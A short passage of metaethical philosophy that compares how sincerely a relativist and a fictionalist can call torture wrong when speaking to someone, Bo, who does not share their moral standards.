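A relativist can therefore speak more sincerely than a fictionalist, at least among people who share her standards. The difference is smaller when she talks to Bo. On Finlay's account, if she calls torture wrong without mentioning a standard, she speaks as if Bo shared hers, though she knows he doesn't. A fictionalist would use the same words, also hoping to change what he does. If Bo asked either of them whether he would have a reason to stop even if he cared about nothing that torture harms, an honest answer would be no, though both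 could still lock him up.
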